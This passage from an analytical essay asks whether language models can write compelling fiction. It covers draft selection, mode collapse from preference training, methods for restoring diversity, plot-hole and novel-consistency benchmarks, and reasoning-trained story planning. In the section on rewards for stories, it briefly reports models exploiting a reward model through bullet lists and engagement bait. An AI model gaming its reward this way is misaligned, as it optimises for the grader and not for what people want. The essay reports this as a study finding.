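where *b* is the share of drafts that are compelling, *h* is the share of those that the selector accepts, and *f* is the share of the other drafts that it wrongly accepts. With a few more cases added, the results are:

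| Compelling drafts (*b*) | Accepted if compelling (*h*) | Accepted if not (*f*) | Compelling picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

When good drafts are rare, the selector's main task is to reject stories that are competent but dull. It can miss half of the good drafts and still do very well if it almost never accepts a dull one, but recognising every good draft barely helps if it accepts bad ones too easily. To reject dull stories, the selector needs a model of what readers have seen before and what they will see coming. Selection therefore moves the reader model from the writer to the selector, along with some of the reasoning, since the selector also has to detect that nobody explained the warm kettle.

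Selection helps a writer that is occasionally good, but not one that produces random permutations, as the last row shows. If only one draft in a million were compelling, even the strict selector in the fourth row would choose wrongly more than 99.9% of the time.

Readers can select stories for themselves. The user who kept restarting Natsuki's story would eventually paste part of a reply into the next prompt and build on it, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the user finally liked one. They compare the restarting to "re-rolling", when players restart a game until they get the conditions they want. A person who selects this way only has to notice their own reaction, not predict how readers will react. In principle, a publisher could do the same on a large scale by releasing thousands of stories and keeping the ones that people finish.

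Selection is slow. With *b* at 1% and *h* at 90%, the selector has to read about 111 drafts for each good one it accepts. That takes around 18 hours if each draft takes ten minutes to read, and over 1,100 hours for novels that take ten hours each. Human readers could manage this for short stories, but hardly for novels.

The arithmetic doesn't require a human, and Prevoyant already had a mechanical selector that compared possible flashbacks and kept the most surprising one. This increased surprise without any clear gain in interest. A model judge, meaning a language model that scores texts in place of human readers, can apply broader criteria, but it may share the writing model's preferences. If the writing model usually puts Ruth's sister in the kitchen and has the two women forgive each other over tea, and the judge rates this as moving, then *f* will be high for the kind of dull draft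 that the writing model produces most often, and having it write more drafts won't fix that.

If a model judge rejected dull drafts as reliably as good human readers do, it would have a reader model in the sense used here, because that sense depends on performance. Premise 4 would then be false of language models in general, even if the model that wrote the drafts lacked a reader model. If only humans can select the drafts, premise 3 is wrong about the writer, but it holds for the whole process because a person still has to recognise which stories are worth reading.

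## The view that training hides abilities the models have

People who reject only premise 4 blame dull stories on post-training and careless prompts. Much of their case came up in a 2025 LessWrong exchange in which the main critic partly changed sides.

### The exchange between Mills, Gwern and Sotala

Justis Mills, who once ran a review of flash fiction, or very short stories, complained that a DeepSeek model "isn't even trying". In March 2025 Mills asked the model for a story good enough for SmokeLong, a leading flash fiction magazine. It wrote about a woman who finds her shadow coiled under the kitchen table, in the shape of somebody she buried six months earlier. Mills thought grief was the most obvious theme for such a piece and a shadow the most obvious metaphor for it. In another DeepSeek story, a couple keep sounds in jars, including the sigh of a hospital ventilator. Mills pointed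 out that if one of them was dying on the ventilator, they could hardly have collected that sound together.

That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a story by a new OpenAI model that he described as good at creative writing. The prompt asked for metafiction, or fiction about its own making, on the theme of AI and grief. The narrator is an AI that begins by listing its instructions. Later it describes an update in which someone pruned its parameters, so it no longer remembers that selenium tastes of rubber bands. Mills saw DeepSeek's habits here too. For an AI, losing part of itself in an update is the obvious counterpart to grief, and the story keeps pairing an abstract idea with a sensory detail.

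Gwern Branwen thought the test was unfair and described a fair one. The prompt should include good examples and ask the model what makes flash fiction work. The model should then list several ideas, pick the best, write the story and revise it a few times. The tester should run about 100 such sessions and compare only the best story with those in a magazine, since magazine editors choose from hundreds or thousands of submissions. Gwern tried a quick version with GPT-4.5, but Mills found the result no better. It was another story about grief, with burial as the metaphor. Gwern answered that the sample stories in the prompt were also mostly about death and grief. When told to avoid those subjects, the model proposed a story about a parking attendant who assigns spaces so that strangers will meet and fall in love.

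By June, Mills had changed opinion, mostly because Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, had shared two scenes by Claude Opus 4. Sotala's rule of thumb was to ask how well a human writer would do with the same prompt. A person trying to write something SmokeLong might accept will probably imitate the magazine's surface style. Sotala usually discussed the characters with the model for 10 to 20 messages before it wrote any prose.

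Mills used a much shorter prompt, which told Claude to trust the reader, avoid clichés and not overdo anything, and then asked for something sparer and happier. In the resulting story, a woman named Sam oversleeps, calls in sick and goes to a farmers' market with her partner, where she buys flowers because they are yellow. Mills thought the story was pretty good and liked that it ended on an image of the flowers in a blue vase, without resolving everything.

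Mills now accepted that AI could write extremely short stories that a decent literary review might plausibly publish. But nothing Mills had generated was good enough for the best magazines, and it remained an open question whether models would write decent novels. Mills also expected the stories to become boring after about 50, because details such as a minor character singing in a courtyard kept coming back.

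It's hard to say whether this vindicates Gwern, because both the model and the prompt had changed. Mills wasn't sure whether older models could have done it all along. One commenter gave Mills's prompt to Claude Opus 3, which was 15 months old, and Mills disliked the result. That suggests the improvement came from the newer model. However, Mills knew which model had written which story, and another commenter preferred the older model's story.

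*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, by Gwern, argues more generally that a chatbot's output only sets a lower bound on what the model can do. Gwern adds that GPT-3's fiction from June 2020 still reads well, although GPT-4 is far better at programming, and attributes this contrast to post-training. Gwern is right about the lower bound, but it can't show how much more the model can do, so it doesn't support Gwern's further inference that the underlying model must be much better than the chatbot.

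By the first half of 2025, Gwern was getting better results by having models brainstorm ideas, rank them and select the best. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) reports that one could finally "curate good stuff" out of the models. Since a person did the curating, this doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the models.

### How preference training can narrow a model's stories

The proposed cause is mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical answers. In preference training, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one the raters prefer. The developers use many such choices to estimate a reward *r*(*y*) for each possible answer *y*. They then adjust the model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models,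 so a small β lets the model drift further.

Suppose for simplicity that training starts from the base model. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of a story under the base model and *p*(*y*) its probability after training. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one story to another can't improve the total. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) to be the same for every story, which gives

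*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

So training multiplies each story's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales.

The next step concerns the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argued that people systematically favour familiar text. They took the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity and split the reward into two parts:

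*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*)

Here *u*(*y*) is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the raters' bias. Putting this into the first formula gives

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*)/β)

Suppose that when the base model writes whole plots for the story of Ruth's kettle, Ruth makes up with her sister in 50% of them, catches a nosy neighbour in 30%, and discovers that her husband faked his death in 20%. If all three plots have equal merit, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. With an exponent of 10, the plot about the sister would get more than 99%.

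This has the same form as lowering the temperature to a third, but applies to whole stories. Raising the temperature afterwards doesn't undo it, because temperature acts on one word at a time.

The husband plot could keep its 20% if the raters liked it enough on its merits to make up for its unfamiliarity, so preference training doesn't have to narrow a model's stories. In this account, familiarity decides between stories that raters otherwise like equally, which is common in fiction because a prompt has many good answers.

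A simpler task shows the same pattern. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was already the most common, so post-training had exaggerated an existing preference.

### Whether raters are to blame

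*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These figures are evidence of a bias, but they don't show how strongly it affects fiction. HelpSteer contains ratings of an assistant's answers. If two answers are equally correct, one may still be clearer, which could make it both more typical and more helpful. The researchers also measured typicality per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 directly into the exponent.

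West and Potts have more direct evidence from poetry, although their study was small. They had a 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions of it write four-line poems, then ran contests on four topics with five poems from each model. Crowd workers compared the poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model won all four contests for originality, and the post-trained models won all four for pleasantness. The base model's winning poem about coffee ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one from a post-trained model begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

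Overall preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If developers train on judgements like these, they will get pleasant poems. (The base model did win one of the four contests for overall preference, although its poems usually ranked near the bottom.)

But raters' preferences can't be the whole cause, because much of the narrowing can happen before preference training begins. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the diversity of two lines of the Olmo 3 model through each stage, on 15 tasks. The line that learned from the worked-out answers of two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and 4 more percentage points in preference training. The line with more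 varied examples lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference training. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as much as raters' preferences.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found something similar for short stories. Stories from one model family, Zephyr, were 25% less surprising per word fragment after fine-tuning, as measured by an unrelated base model, and preference training didn't increase the drop. For a second family, OLMo-2, the drop was 9% and also came at the fine-tuning stage.

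Other work does point to training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, though the study used factual questions. According to *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data.

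### Asking for several stories at once

If post-training hides variety without destroying it, a different prompt might bring it back. Zhang and colleagues proposed asking for several answers with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In their example, a model asked five times for one joke told the same one every time, about coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Asking for a list can avoid this repetition because the most typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes.

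The researchers had a range of models continue 100 story openings, 30 times each. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between the continuations. Diversity was 22% with an ordinary prompt, 30% when the prompt asked for a list of five, and 35% when it also asked for probabilities. Having the model think step by step first raised the score to 38%.

Human readers noticed less of a difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with the list and 3.06 with the probabilities. The gain for jokes was much larger, from 1.83 to 3.01.

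In a model judge's ratings, the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. More elaborate versions, such as the one with step-by-step thinking, improved quality on the larger models.

The probabilities themselves may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a prompt that asked for all the answers. But that test used questions with many valid answers, and in the readers' ratings above, only the version with probabilities made stories noticeably more varied.

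In one comparison, the method recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training, which is good evidence that at least some of the variety is still there. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that prompting alone can't fix the loss, but they tested stopping a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning, not asking for lists.

### Rewarding variety

Developers can also change what they reward. Ordinary preference training teaches the model to favour the best-scoring story over the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead picks preferred stories that are rare as well as good. Compared with the ordinary method, this made stories 74.6% more diverse but lowered their quality score by 6.4%.

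Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, defined variety in more literary terms. They first trained two small models on 18 million tokens of fiction. Then they had them write groups of stories for the same prompt and gave each story a reward in two steps:

1. A quality score checked that the story followed the prompt, was complete and contained no comments about itself. A story below a set threshold got no credit for variety.
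2. A story above the threshold earned more if its genre, style and tone were not already overrepresented in the group, and if few other stories used the same names.

The threshold keeps the model from earning rewards for nonsense that merely looks different. On average, the method scored more than 9% higher on diversity measures than alternative approaches, with about the same overall quality. However, the reward doesn't measure whether a reader would see the ending coming, so a model could satisfy it by writing one competent romance, one competent western and so on, each with fresh names.

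Another approach uses the base model directly. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses a router to switch between a base model and a post-trained one. In long creative pieces, the turning points and emotional intensity varied much more than in the post-trained model's own work, at comparable quality. On a separate diversity benchmark, combining two post-trained models instead worked significantly less well, which suggests that the variety came from the base model. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) avoids running two models by fine-tuning one on passages tagged as creative, so that it learns where in a text to be inventive.

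### Base models lose the thread

The main objection to this view is that some of the variety in base models' writing comes from their mistakes. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked the base version of Llama 3.1 405B for a poem about a hamster driving a jeep. One reply was a garbled exam question about Charlotte Brontë's godmother, and another was a rambling free-verse poem in which the hamster turns left and right and "doesn't go". A third was a childish rhyme, which one commenter preferred to Claude's story about Sam. Mills thought base models had more potential for fiction but needed a huge amount of sampling and pruning.

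Karouzos and colleagues measured this trade-off. For each prompt from a Reddit writing forum, the base model's 16 stories had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different ones. After post-training, the figure was about 2.6, yet a model judge preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A third line of models, trained without fine-tuning or preference training, kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

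Nik Khah and Bahreini found very little sign that the judge, itself a post-trained model, shares the other models' preference for predictable stories. When they asked judges which of two stories was better, post-training increased the preference for the more predictable one by at most 2.7 percentage points on an average pair, the upper end of their estimate. They tested only small models, so larger judges could differ. They also tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable for a follow-up test, but their methods often broke the stories.

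Li and colleagues compared both kinds of model with professional writers. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at various points, had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
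| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's continuations were melodramatic, and post-training overcorrected. It also overcorrected the variation in style, which was about six times the human level in the base model's continuations and about half the human level after post-training. Li and colleagues write that post-training moved the emotions further from human writing. But by their own figures, in percentage points, it moved conflict and surprise closer to human writing and left neutral sentences just as far from it. They also didn't ask readers which continuations were more compelling.

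So it would be wrong to conclude that base models have all the abilities of a novelist and that post-training merely suppresses them. The case against premise 4, which says that models lack reasoning and a model of the reader, has another gap, because these experiments mostly measure variety, and a model could produce varied plots without either ability.

The first formula is consistent with a more modest version of the view. Suppose 1% of a base model's stories are compelling, and raters give them a reward 4β higher than the rest. Training then multiplies the odds of a compelling story by e⁴, or about 55, raising the share from 1% to 36%. The arithmetic is the same as for selecting from a pile of drafts, but the selection happens during training, so the user benefits every time. This works only if the raters can recognise the compelling stories and prefer them. The crowd workers mostly did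 not do this with poems when they chose pleasant ones over original ones.

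## Can language models keep a long story consistent?

Premise 4, that language models do not reason about stories or anything else, is now false as a general claim. Researchers at Apple published what looked like strong evidence for it in mid-2025, but models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The evidence on whether models reason well about stories is more mixed.

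### From puzzles to proofs

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time, and used a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

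On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, and models began to fail at about eight. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

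Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked models as failing for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs, which has no solution if the boat holds three people. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right.

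The River Crossing point settles the impossible cases, but Claude also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The rest of the reply is weaker. Lawsen concedes that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi well before their answers would have run out of space. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Apple had probably found a real but narrow weakness in the models of early 2025, which couldn't carry out hundreds of exact steps without a mistake.

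The mathematical results of 2026 are much better evidence about reasoning in general. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

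Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the models had no proof to copy. If reasoning means working out what follows from given facts in unfamiliar cases, the strongest models can reason. The sceptic can still say that they lack a model of the reader. That alone would be enough for the sceptic's argument, and mathematical results aren't evidence either way.

The proofs are also only indirect evidence about plots. Unlike a proof, a story leaves most of its assumptions unstated. For example, the plot of the story about Ruth's kettle depends on the fact that dead men don't make tea, but the story never mentions this. And because a computer can check a proof, a system can discard failed attempts until one works. According to Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve a famous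 problem about how fluids move. A search like that would be much less useful for a novel, because no program can reliably identify which drafts are consistent.

Keeping a novel consistent is in one way more like solving the Tower of Hanoi than finding a proof, because each step is easy but has to fit the result of hundreds of earlier steps.

### Finding plot holes

A more direct test is whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, made such stories by editing human ones, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. Suppose the first act of a story says that Ruth's house has no telephone. Their method worked like this:

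1. A language model picked out a fact from the first act that mattered to the plot, but not so much that changing it would wreck the story.
2. Another model rewrote the whole story as if the fact were false. Ruth now has a telephone and uses it in the third act to call the police.
3. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so Ruth makes a call from a house without a telephone.
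4. A model filtered out failed attempts, and at least three people checked each remaining story.

About 70% of the stories passed the human check. The final test had 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 unedited ones, and a model had to say which were which, so guessing would be right about half the time. A second set used longer fairy tales.

| | Short stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words on average) |
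|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o (step-by-step prompt) | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 53% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | not tested |

The best model matched the students on the short stories, but every model did badly on stories of only a few thousand words. Letting o1 reason for longer made little difference. On a stricter score that also required models to locate the contradiction, o1 got 0.53 on the longer stories, while a program that always answered "no error" would have got 0.51.

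The models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, miscounted how many characters were still alive, and objected to magic in fairy tales. The students rarely made such reasoning errors and mostly overlooked details. Mistaking a bluff for a contradiction is the most worrying error for fiction, because a plot like that of *Pride and Prejudice* depends on a character who lies.

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second model call to verify its findings, to check model-written stories for plot holes. It reported errors in 14% of the original short tales and in 27% to 53% of modern retellings of them, depending on which model wrote the retellings. It also reported errors in 31% of the original longer fairy tales and at least 45% of their summaries. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude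 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was still asleep when he chased the prince.

The dragon is a clear error, but some of the others are debatable. The researchers count a talking horse in a modern city as a plot hole if nobody reacts, yet many readers would accept that as magical realism. The detector was also wrong about a quarter of the time on the short stories, and a fairy tale retold for generations is a hard standard for a first draft. These models probably did make more errors than the original tellers, since the increase is large, but the exact rates don't mean much.

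Some evidence also suggests that models register contradictions. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compared coherent stories with incoherent versions of them and found that the two could be told apart from a model's internal activity. The model may still not use this information when it answers questions about a story or writes one. Training may help with answering questions. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained models on the plot-hole test, where they started only slightly above chance.

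### Questions about whole novels

The best-known test on full-length books is NoCha, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). The team asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. In an example on NoCha's website, from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. To choose correctly, the model has to recognize that the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

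Each model received the whole book and had to label both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%. Other readers of the books agreed with about 97% of the labels, though that figure is for single claims, which are easier to get right than pairs. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book. Models also did worse on speculative fiction with extensive world-building, as one would expect if they relied partly on knowledge of the real world or other books rather than on the story's rules.

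Later models did better on similar tests. Fiction.Live tested how well models follow complicated stories, and The Decoder reported the results. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did about equally well on texts of up to roughly 96,000 words. At 144,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel, o3's score dropped sharply while Gemini's remained stable.

Following a story is easier than judging whether something new fits it. *PRELUDE* (2025) asked models whether new material about a novel's characters was consistent with the book. People scored about 82%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell more than 15% short of them. Models given the text of the book tended to reject too much material over minor or debatable inconsistencies. Novelists make this kind of judgement constantly, since each new chapter has to fit the ones before it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the models of late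 2026, so its score is little evidence of what they can do.

### Why length matters

Suppose Ruth's story grows into a novel. In chapter 2, the coffin stays closed at the funeral because her husband isn't in it. In chapter 20, Ruth remembers kissing his cold forehead before the undertaker shut the lid. Each scene is plausible on its own in a story about grief, but the two contradict each other.

Every new fact in a story has to agree with all the earlier ones, so a story with *n* facts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. If every pair had the same small chance of conflicting, a novel ten times as long as a short story would contain about a hundred times as many contradictions, or ten times as many per page.

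In practice the problem doesn't seem to grow that fast. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had another model, o4-mini, search the stories for contradictions. Longer stories had more contradictions, but about the same number per page. *ConWriter* (2026) found, on a limited sample, that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. The likely reason is that most pairs of facts can't conflict. The colour of the sister's eyes, for example, has nothing to do with the coffin. When the model writes chapter 20, it only has to find the few earlier facts that matter there, and attention lets it look back at any of them.

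Li and colleagues' results for five of the models show how much they differ:

| Model | Average story length (words) | Contradictions found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

If GPT-5's rate held for a novel of 100,000 words, the checker would find about one contradiction in it. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate it would find about five. This is far better than one would expect from the plot-hole tests, and it suggests that models can avoid contradictions more easily than they can find them. A writer can simply not mention the telephone again, while a reader looking for errors has to consider everything. (GPT-5's lead might also seem to show that reasoning helps, but these models differ in many other ways.)

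The extrapolation is risky because none of these stories came close to the length of a novel. The checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories, so the true rates could be nearly twice as high. It may also overcount, because it can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction. For example, it might count Wickham's and Darcy's conflicting accounts of their past in *Pride and Prejudice* as an error. Li and colleagues also give no error rate for human novelists.

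Most of the errors concerned factual details or the order and timing of events. Stories typically established a fact 15–30% of the way through and contradicted it at 40–60%. Point-of-view errors, however, usually came soon after the text they contradicted. Two Qwen models were less certain what to write next in passages with errors. Entropy, which measures that uncertainty, was 12% higher there than in the whole text for the larger model and 19% higher for the smaller one. Li and colleagues suggest having a program check the story whenever the model becomes unusually uncertain.

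ConWriter's approach is more general. It keeps a memory of the story, checks new text against it and repairs any inconsistencies. Human novelists do the same with notes and copy-editors. Memory and checking don't require a new kind of model, so contradictions look like one of the easier problems to fix in machine-written fiction.

### How much consistency readers need

Readers forgive many contradictions, or never notice them. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the next. The philosopher David Lewis used this inconsistency as an example of a fiction that contradicts itself, and proposed that we decide what is true in such a story by considering corrected versions close to the original. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey disappears and later returns without explanation. Cervantes joked about this in the second part,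 and the book's reputation survived.

Even people looking for errors miss most of them. Li and colleagues had the 200 stories with planted errors searched by two professional web novelists, who found only 17% of the errors. The novelists can't have read closely, since they finished in two days and earned a dollar per story. But most people who read for pleasure aren't looking for contradictions.

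How much of the plot depends on an error matters more than the number of errors. Ahuja and colleagues cite a distinction by the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan between harmless plot holes and ones that damage the plot. If the eyes of Ruth's sister are blue in chapter 3 and brown in chapter 19, a copy-editor will fix it and few readers would have cared. The kiss at the coffin ruins the book, because the husband's return is believable only if nobody saw the body. Even a small detail can matter this much in a detective story, because readers expect to be able to work out the solution. A count of errors per 10,000 words gives the eyes and the kiss equal weight, so a model with a low error rate could still write novels with errors that ruin the plot.

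A story can also be free of contradictions without being coherent in Aristotle's sense, which requires events to follow from one another. The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to write a story in which little happens. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student, says that chapters written by AI are full of explanation and conversation but contain few irreversible changes. This is one reader's impression, but checking for contradictions would not reveal such a fault.

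Ilinykh and colleagues tried to measure how well stories hang together. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes the study, which Lappin also worked on. They took 60 stories that crowd workers had written about sequences of film images and had five models write about the same sequences. They then scored five things:

- how consistently the story keeps referring to the same people and things
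- how varied the unstated links between sentences are, such as cause or contrast
- how the topic changes
- how long characters stay in the story
- how closely mentions of characters match the images

People did better than the models on every measure except the last, with an average score of 0.50 against 0.32 to 0.45. With a longer prompt that asked for more detail, people scored 0.48 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.46. The human stories were also harder for other models to predict, so their coherence didn't come from being predictable.

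A gap of 0.02 between crowd workers and a model from 2024 is too small to support Lappin's conclusion that the models' stories lack the underlying coherence and creativity of human ones. The measures also have little to do with plot. A story could keep the same characters throughout, link its sentences in many ways, and still have Ruth kiss a man who was never in the coffin.

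## Does more reasoning make better fiction?

If compelling fiction depends on reasoning, models that reason better should write better stories. Researchers can test this because several models come in versions with and without reasoning. Much better stories from the reasoning versions would support premise 2, that coherence takes reasoning. A small improvement would be harder to interpret, because fiction may not need reasoning, the models may not use their reasoning when they write, or the test stories may be too short to need much of it.

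### Rewards for proofs and rewards for stories

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets it right twice. The right attempts earn a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0. A common training method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right attempts 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. It then makes every part of the right attempts, including the working, more probable, and every part of the wrong ones less probable. If checking a step tends to lead to right answers, the model learns to check its steps without anyone having to grade the working.

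No program can check whether Ruth's story is good. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) instead scores responses with a reward model trained on people's preferences. This lets a model practise reasoning on any request, but it also reintroduces the weaknesses of preference training, such as rewarding pleasant poems over original ones. The models also learned to exploit the reward. Those that answered directly overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

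*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model with checks that are easier to automate. One check rewards length, so an essay requested at 3,000 words earns full marks if it has between 2,700 and 3,300. Another penalises repetition, because a model can reach the right length by writing nearly the same paragraph over and over. Only the reward model's score can reflect whether an ending makes sense, and that score is an estimate of what people would prefer.

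### Predicting the real next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, found a substitute that needs no raters. They reasoned that a good plan for a chapter should make the chapter that the author really wrote easier to predict. They took 30 books published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and trained on 22 of them:

1. The model received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
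2. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. An untrained copy of the model measured how predictable the real chapter was, with and without the plan.
4. The plan earned a reward that depended on the difference.

The measure was perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits. An average of 4 bits per word fragment, for example, gives a perplexity of 16. The improvement was

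100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

A plan received a reward of 0 if the improvement was below 0.05%, 0.5 if it was at least 0.05% but below 1%, 0.9 if it was at least 1% but below 2%, and 1 if it was 2% or more. A 2% improvement is only about 0.03 bits per fragment, but over a 2,000-fragment chapter it makes the author's exact text about 2⁵⁸ times as probable.

A chapter can be good without resembling the one the author wrote, but a clever plan that put the neighbour in the kitchen would score little or nothing if the author had put Ruth's husband there. However, the synopsis usually settles such questions in advance. It would include Ruth finding her husband alive, leaving the model to plan only how the scene unfolds. The experiment therefore tested whether reasoning helps a model develop somebody else's plot, which is much easier than inventing one.

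Gurung and Lapata compared four ways of using a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It wrote the chapter with no plan, with a plan from untrained reasoning, or with a plan from trained reasoning. In the fourth version they trained it to imitate real chapters directly. People who worked in creative writing then chose between chapters, with 20 pairs for each comparison:

| Share preferring the version named first | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
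|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan vs no plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Trained plan vs untrained plan | 64.7% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Untrained plan vs no plan | 66.7% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Trained plan vs imitation | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

The imitating model did badly mainly because it repeated itself. The other overall results suggest that reasoning helps and that training the reasoning helps further, but the samples are tiny. The 64.7% would come from 11 wins and 6 losses, with 3 ties left out, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in six. They would reach 76.5% or better about one time in 40.

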